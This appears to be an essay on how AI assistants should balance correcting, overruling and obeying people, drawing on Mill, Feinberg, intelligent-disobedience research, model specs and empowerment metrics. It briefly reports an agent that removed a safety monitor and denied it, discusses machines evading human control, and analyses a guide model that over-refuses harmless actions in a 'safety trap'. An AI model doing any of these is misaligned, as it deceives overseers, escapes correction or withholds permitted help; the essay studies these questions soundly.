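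The test has to be unassisted because assistance hides errors. If the driver's true error is 0.5 but the assistant reduces it to 0.1, the rule will withdraw help from someone who still needs it. The tests should take place somewhere safe, such as an empty car park, and emergency braking should never fade. The wheelchair trainer similarly kept limiting large errors as its guidance weakened.

A language model can give weaker guidance by offering a hint instead of an answer. GPT Tutor, the best-tested example, mainly prevented harm. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that other assistants that restrict answers have also prevented losses but have not yet left people better off than working without AI. In the paper's own experiment, people handed less of their thinking over to the assistant when they received metacognitive feedback, which prompts people to think about how they are learning.

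*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) suggests asking people to try a problem before they get help. In its logic-puzzle experiment, people asked a simulated AI for help more often when requests were cheaper, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. How much of the reasoning they still did themselves predicted their later skill better than how often they asked. People chose whether to ask, so weaker players may have asked more. Trying first is also a limited safeguard, since people in the heart-sound trial still abandoned right answers after doing so.

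When a car is drifting towards a cyclist, the assistant has no time to give the driver a hint. It could correct the drift and explain it afterwards, for example by showing the driver at the end of the journey where it stepped in and what it detected. The driver would still miss the practice of correcting the error, but would at least know that it had happened.

Regular practice without the assistant is the most direct remedy for disuse, and *AI as Teammate* describes it as the most straightforward in principle. But none of these experiments compared different schedules, so they don't show how often a doctor or driver would need to practise. Practice can also put other people at risk. If AI does help doctors find adenomas, doctors practising without it will miss some that they would have found with it. Using recorded cases and simulators avoids this risk, but they need to include the rare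 failures that people would have to handle.

Unassisted sessions also show who needs more practice. Yao reports that a committee at MIT has suggested allowing unrestricted AI on assignments in courses that ban it in the main assessment. A student who has let the AI do all the work would then find out at the exam that they need more practice, so a short unassisted test earlier in the course would be more useful.

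### When losing a skill is acceptable

People have given up many skills without much harm, and an assistant that preserves every skill would waste their time. Yao argues that routine skill loss looks harmless if AI is always available and reliable, but not where AI is weak or absent.

Whether an assistant makes a driver safer overall depends on how often it is on. Suppose, for illustration, that a driver makes 10 serious errors per 1,000 hours without an assistant and 4 with one, but after years of relying on it would make 16 when it was off. The assistant prevents 6 errors per 1,000 hours when it is on, and the lost skill adds 6 when it is off, so the driver makes fewer errors overall if it is on more than half the time. But it may switch off mainly in snow or heavy rain, when an error does more damage. If errors then are five times as harmful, the assistant has to be on more than about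 83% of the time to prevent more harm than the lost skill causes.

How an assistant fails also matters. If a spelling corrector stops working, the writer can see a misspelt word and look it up. A powered wheelchair that stops when its sensors fail may strand its user, but it won't drive them down the stairs. A lane-keeping assistant that switches off without a clear warning on a fast bend fails much less safely, because the driver has to notice the failure and steer at the same moment. Wheelchair users whose disability prevents them from steering precisely may also have no skill to lose, in which case an assistant that gradually reduced its help would only take away their mobility.

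Some people need the skill even if the assistant is always available, because their job is to catch its mistakes. The programmers who used AI fell furthest behind in debugging, which they would need to find errors in the code it wrote. A company could accept its programmers forgetting a library's commands, since they can look those up. It would be much riskier to rely on them to check code after they have lost the ability to tell when it is wrong.

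## Correcting a mistake or overruling a choice

John Stuart Mill argues in *On Liberty* (1859) that if someone is about to walk onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, anyone may seize them and turn them back. He says this doesn't really infringe the person's liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the person does not desire to fall into the river.

Mill assumes here that the bridge will certainly give way. If crossing is only risky, he thinks others may warn the person but not use force, since nobody else can judge whether the person's reason for crossing is worth the risk. He makes exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to reflect. The last exception would cover a driver absorbed in a phone.

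The argument covers only the risks that people pose to themselves. Mill had no objection to stopping someone from injuring others, so his bridge example isn't needed to justify an assistant that keeps a car from hitting a cyclist. The example matters more for a powered wheelchair whose user is heading for a steep ramp with nobody else nearby.

### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished two versions. Soft paternalism allows interference only when a choice isn't voluntary enough, for example because the person lacks a crucial fact, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism also allows interference with choices that are informed and fully voluntary. Feinberg defended the soft version and doubted that it was really paternalism, since it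 protects people from something they haven't chosen.

Gerald Dworkin, in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, explains the difference between soft and hard paternalism with Mill's example of a person about to cross an unsafe bridge. A soft paternalist must let the person cross once it is clear that they know the bridge's condition, while a hard paternalist may sometimes still stop them. Dworkin also distinguishes interfering with people's means from interfering with their ends. If a wheelchair user wants to reach the garden, slowing the chair on the ramp corrects the means, while refusing to go because the garden is cold replaces the user's end.

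An assistant usually can't tell which case it faces. Suppose the wheelchair's software estimates a 0.3 probability that the user hasn't noticed how steep the ramp is, 0.5 that the user has noticed and accepts the risk, and 0.2 that the ramp is no danger to this user. A designer who is a soft paternalist counts only the first case as an error, so p is 0.3. A designer who is a hard paternalist counts the first two, so p is 0.8. If mistakes are equally bad, the earlier threshold of 0.55 applies, so the soft paternalist's assistant defers and the hard paternalist's overrides. Better sensors wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the two designers define an error differently.

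Stopping for a moment is often better than either. The chair could halt at the top of the ramp, announce the slope and move on if the user pushes the joystick again. A wrong override then delays the user briefly instead of preventing the trip. If that lowers W to 5 and c to 2, with E still at 100, the threshold falls to about 0.07, so even the soft paternalist's chair should stop. This assumes that everyone who hadn't noticed the slope turns back after hearing about it. But some will push again out of habit, and a hand spasm can look like a second command.

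A car halfway past a cyclist can't pause in this way. An assistant may also be too quick to call a surprising choice involuntary. Feinberg sensibly wanted stronger evidence that a choice was voluntary when the possible harm was greater or harder to reverse. But an assistant with a poor model of its user will find many sound choices surprising, and if it treats each of them as confusion, it practises hard paternalism under the name of soft paternalism.

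### Consent given in advance

People sometimes authorise others to overrule them later. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so he can hear the Sirens, and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. Dworkin used the story in a 1972 essay to argue that some restrictions respect a person's will even while the person protests. GAMSTOP, Britain's self-exclusion scheme for online gambling, works similarly. Gamblers choose a period of at least six months during which licensed sites must refuse them, and they cannot cancel it early.

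Odysseus could tell his crew what would cause his bad judgement, what to do about it and when it would end. Most agreements with software are vaguer. Suppose a writer tells her email program on Monday to hold any angry message to her manager until the next morning. Late on Thursday she writes one and orders the program to send it. If she is just furious, this is the situation she planned for, and the program should hold the message. But she might write much the same message if she had learned at noon that the manager had approved a dangerous product, thought about it all day and decided that Monday's rule was a mistake.

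A person can sincerely change their mind without learning any new facts. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and plans to give them to the peasants. He signs a document that gives the land away, which only his wife can revoke. Because he expects his ideals to fade, he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to. Years later he does ask, calmly and with his faculties intact. Unlike Odysseus's crew, his wife can't put the request down to confusion, so she has to choose between his earlier wishes and his current ones.

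The person has a strong claim to change his mind, since he will live with the result. But if sincerity were enough to cancel an agreement, nobody could bind themselves, because the furious writer is sincere too. A delay is a reasonable compromise where time allows. The email program could accept the cancellation but wait two hours before applying it, since a considered decision will often outlast anger. It would need an exception for messages that can't wait, which the writer should agree to on Monday.

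When an assistant is steering, the driver should be able to cancel its override immediately. A driver who switched on lane-keeping last year agreed to have careless drifting corrected, which is little evidence of what they want when they are next to a cyclist today. The driver also can't consent on the cyclist's behalf. The exception is when a person agreed to the override specifically for moments when they couldn't judge, as a fighter pilot does by accepting automatic recovery in case of a blackout.

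### Guide dogs and machines that refuse

Trainers teach guide dogs to refuse a command to step into the road when a car is coming. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that AI teammates should have the same ability, and describes what this might look like at six levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the machine normally does | What disobedience would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Follows a fixed routine | Nothing, though a fault can look like it |
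| 1 | Supports the person's actions | Offering help or corrections nobody requested |
| 2 | Does defined parts of a task alone | Ignoring an unsafe command |
| 3 | Acts alone in some conditions | Taking control from the person for a while |
| 4 | Acts alone within constraints | Breaking a constraint in an emergency |
| 5 | Acts alone in all conditions | Rejecting its mission |

A guide dog that won't step off the kerb is at level 2, and one that pulls its handler round an obstacle is at level 3. At level 4, a car might break the speed limit for a passenger in a medical emergency.

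Mirsky and Peter Stone developed five steps that a machine should go through before overriding anyone. It needs a standing goal, such as keeping the handler safe, and it must understand the immediate command. It then infers the handler's plan and checks it against the goal and the command. If they conflict, it proposes an alternative, asks for clarification or, if necessary, overrides. Inferring the plan lets the machine object earlier. A guide robot might find the next turn safe but see that the route leads to a crossing the handler can't manage, and suggest another way while there is still time to discuss it.

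Level 1 is the weakest part of the scale. Mirsky leaves the decision on a correction with the user, yet one of the examples is a grammar checker that corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. That goes well beyond support. The user may be a lawyer who chose the odd wording on purpose, and dismissing the suggestion is evidence that they did.

The guide dog is also an unusually favourable case. The handler can't see the car, doesn't want to be hit and expects the dog to refuse now and then. When it does, both stay safely on the pavement, whereas a lane-keeping assistant has no equivalent of standing still. Mirsky's best reply is that a completely obedient dog would walk a blind person into traffic, and that the proposal has limits: researchers should start where human and machine share the same goals, define clearly where the machine may act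 alone, and leave ultimate control with its human designers. Mirsky also warns that someone could exploit a machine's ability to disobey by persuading it to disregard its own safeguards.

Refusing too often is a less dramatic danger. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the handler and guide as two players. At each step the handler proposes an action, and the guide either obeys and carries it out or disobeys and leaves everything as it was. The handler can recognise an action that reaches the goal, but only the guide can tell harmful actions from harmless ones. The guide gains 1 point for blocking a harmful action and loses 1 for blocking any other.

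Suppose the handler and guide are on a traffic island and every way off it leads into fast traffic. The handler keeps proposing to cross, and the guide scores each time it refuses. Hornig and Mirsky call this a safety trap, a set of states from which no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads back into the set. The guide scores more there than at the destination, where the game ends and it scores nothing.

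Hornig and Mirsky show that if the goal is reachable from the start, two players who both choose optimally will reach it. Their proof assumes that the surroundings don't change and the guide makes no mistakes. They see an advantage in not having to reward the guide for reaching the goal, since designers can then concentrate on safety. But the guide's scores also penalise it for refusing the harmless step onto the island, when a refusal would have been most useful. A small penalty for every step short of the goal would give the guide a reason to plan ahead.

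### Who gets the last word

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) agree in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that useful machines must sometimes refuse. They add that a machine should always give its reasons. Because machines make mistakes too, they think people should often be able to overrule a refusal, depending on the reason for it.

| Reason for refusing | Can the user insist? |
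|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| It endangers the user | Yes |
| It endangers other people or the surroundings | No |
| It endangers the machine | In an emergency |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| It is inefficient | In an emergency |

To insist on an order, the user must have the authority to do so and accept liability. If the order is unethical or illegal, they must also understand which norm the machine would violate by following it.

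The second and third rows follow Mill closely, but Slavkovik and colleagues aren't consistent about the second, because elsewhere in the paper they hold that a blind person should not be able to order a robot guide dog into the path of a car running a red light. Timing removes most of the conflict. The person gave the order without knowing about the car, so even a soft paternalist would let the robot refuse and explain. By the time the person has heard the explanation and could insist, the car has probably gone.

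The fifth row is harder to defend. Slavkovik and colleagues give another example, in which an assistant refuses to write and send phishing emails because doing so is immoral. If the user overrules the refusal by accepting liability, the victims still lose their money. Slavkovik and colleagues regard machines as tools that extend a person's will, but they already make an exception for danger to bystanders, who haven't agreed to the risk. The same reasoning applies to bystanders who might lose their savings.

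But the machine may be wrong, and a robot guide that mistakes a parked car for a moving one would leave its owner on the kerb indefinitely if nobody could overrule it. The owner could ask a passer-by whether the road was clear and then insist on crossing, which takes a few seconds and needs no technical skill. Letting the person insist is practical when a machine refuses to act. If it has already turned a car's steering wheel, insisting comes too late, and the driver needs a way to overpower it.

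### The case for obedience

The essay *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025) argues for AI systems whose only goal is to follow the letter and spirit of their instructions and report accurately on what they did. Such a system wouldn't need to love humanity or be incapable of harm. On this view, intelligence and obedience are independent, so a very capable machine can still be a tool.

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) makes responding to human correction the machine's only goal. The paper's training text describes an agent that acts in plain view, takes actions that are easy to reverse, and shuts down without protest. In a LessWrong discussion, *Claude's new constitution*, a commenter reports a related argument for obedience, that a machine with long-term goals of its own may conclude it should evade human control for the greater good, while one that only follows its current instructions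 has less reason to do so.

This position is closer to soft paternalism than it first appears. If a driver has told the car to keep to its lane, the car is doing what the driver meant when it corrects a careless drift. An obedient assistant can therefore correct mistakes if somebody has authorised it to. But it still has to decide whether an unsignalled move out of the lane is a lapse or a new instruction, and it can't settle that from a commitment to obey. The theorems on obedience discussed earlier raise the same problem, since they depend on how often people err and on whether the machine has the right model of them.

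*Machines of Faithful Obedience* itself raises the most serious objection. Governments have sometimes depended on people who would not do as they were told. The essay's examples include Edward Snowden, who leaked evidence of mass surveillance, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. A state with an unlimited supply of capable, obedient machines would have no such people in the way. The essay proposes keeping humans in high-stakes roles, making sure they don't merely rubber-stamp the machine's decisions, and requiring government systems to put the law above their orders.

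That answer leaves disobedience to people, who at least bear responsibility for it. But it works only if they can judge the machine's advice, which the heart-sound trial suggests is difficult. It also requires the machine to obey the law, so a government's machine would still refuse some of the government's orders.

### What developers tell their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it wants models to follow a chain of command rather than pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. The chain consists of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and models should follow it even when some people would disagree with the result. OpenAI argues that it would otherwise have to settle moral questions for everyone.

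OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions well enough to use judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. One of the revised Spec's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

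OpenAI's Model Spec, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants as "substituting its own judgment". OpenAI's example is again an angry email. The model may point out that the user could regret sending it and help them reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have made. This is a soft paternalist's rule without the force, since the model may warn the user but not stop them.

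Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) takes a similar position on choices that affect only the person making them. Anthropic wants Claude, its AI model, to respect people's choices, including ones it wouldn't make. When someone wants help with a legal activity that is dangerous only to them, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. The two companies differ more in method. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue.

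Written guidance is most useful where reasonable people would disagree, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers. A model that learns not to block an angry email may not have learned how to handle the writer's instruction from Monday. The documents also don't establish how models behave. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

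### Control measured in bits

Some researchers have tried to make respect for autonomy something a machine can calculate. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure called *empowerment* in 2005. It is the greatest amount of information that a person's actions A can carry about the state S′ that follows:

empowerment = max I(A; S′),

where the maximum is over all the ways the person might choose actions. The quantity I, mutual information, is the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about what happens next.

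If a wheelchair user can reliably reach any of four rooms, their empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. An assistant that takes them to the kitchen whatever they do reduces it to 0 bits. An assistant that blocks one room reduces it to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. An assistant that obeys half the time and otherwise picks one of the four rooms at random reduces it to about 0.45 bits, because the user's command no longer reliably determines where the chair goes.

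With this approach, the assistant doesn't need to know which room the user wants. Du and colleagues (2020), in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment*, trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment instead of inferring a goal. This helped when goal inference fails because the goal is ambiguous or missing from the assistant's list of possible goals. Exact empowerment is too slow to compute for continuous movement, so they used a faster proxy based on how widely the possible future states spread out. They tested it with people playing Lunar Lander, the rocket-landing game from the earlier experiments on shared autonomy.

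*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) presents a way to estimate the influence of a person's actions in larger problems. The method trains a neural network to recognise which future states tend to follow which actions, then rewards the assistant for strengthening that link. This method outperformed earlier empowerment methods in a grid with obstacles and in a cooperative cooking game. The people in those tests were simulated, so the results don't show whether a real person would feel helped.

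*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis et al., 2025) extended the idea to language models. Its coding assistant learns from existing programs to write the predictable part of what comes next and to stop where the programmer's next choice becomes hard to predict. In a study with 18 people, 14 preferred it to a strong alternative. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 31% higher rate. But predictable code can still involve a decision. If a programmer had deliberately left out a standard safety check, the assistant would tend to suggest it anyway.

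Empowerment also fails in stranger ways. An assistant that always turned left when the user steered right, and vice versa, would still score the full 2 bits, because the user's commands would still determine the outcome. The user would have control in the mathematical sense but would crash into the first wall. The measure also doesn't account for what people value, so a fourth room the user never visits counts as much as the bathroom. And because keeping options open scores well, an assistant that looks several steps ahead may discourage commitments the person is glad to make, such as buying a non-refundable ticket. Looking ahead does have a clear benefit when it comes to crashes, since a crash ends the person's control over everything afterwards and preventing one therefore raises the score.

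Helping a user can also reduce other people's control. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant, its user and a bystander in small grids. The assistant might, for instance, clear a path for its user by pushing an obstacle into the bystander's way. The bystander lost control in 27% to 96% of the generated environments, depending heavily on the assistant's objective and abilities. These percentages can't be carried over to homes or hospitals because the grids are artificial. An earlier version of the paper, *When Empowerment Disempowers*, found that maximising both people's empowerment together reduced the harm but left the user with less reward. Designers who measure empowerment therefore still have to make a moral judgement about whose empowerment counts.

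### Handing over a decision in conversation

An AI model can also reduce people's control over their own lives without blocking anything. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, using an automated tool designed to protect users' privacy. The work came largely from Anthropic, Claude's developer.

They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above a landscape they care about, or draft a public comment that misstates their view. In the last case, the person could have written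 their own comment, so their empowerment in the mathematical sense, which is measured in bits, is unchanged.

The researchers don't count every kind of dependence as disempowering. By their definition, losing the ability to navigate by the stars is harmless if GPS serves the same purpose, and deferring to someone is disempowering only if it distorts a person's beliefs, values or actions.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious potential to distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, or under 1,500 in the whole sample. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which the researchers treat as a risk factor, not as disempowerment. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In some of these, Claude wrote complete romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges and told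 users when to send them, and the users seemed to send them unchanged.

These figures measure potential harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or does next. The count could be too high, because someone who asks for the wording of a difficult message may already know what they want to say. It could also be too low, because Sharma and colleagues analysed single conversations and would miss a dependence that builds up over months. They did find some people who said they had been harmed, including users who sent messages drafted by the AI and later regretted them, with phrases such as "It wasn't me."

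Moderate or severe potential also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated. The mix of people who leave ratings may have changed, and the researchers don't attribute the rise to any particular model.

Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to the average conversation. A model trained to predict which answers people prefer, using helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as criteria, also sometimes favoured the more disempowering reply. Sharma and colleagues suggest that short-term approval may be a poor guide to what people want in the long run, but accept that this approval may also reflect a robust desire to defer.

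If so, refusing to write the message would overrule a fairly ordinary choice, since people have always asked friends what to say. Claude could instead ask what the user wants the other person to understand, and then draft the message whether or not the user answers. Asking takes a few seconds and gives the user a chance to notice that they hadn't decided what they wanted to get across.
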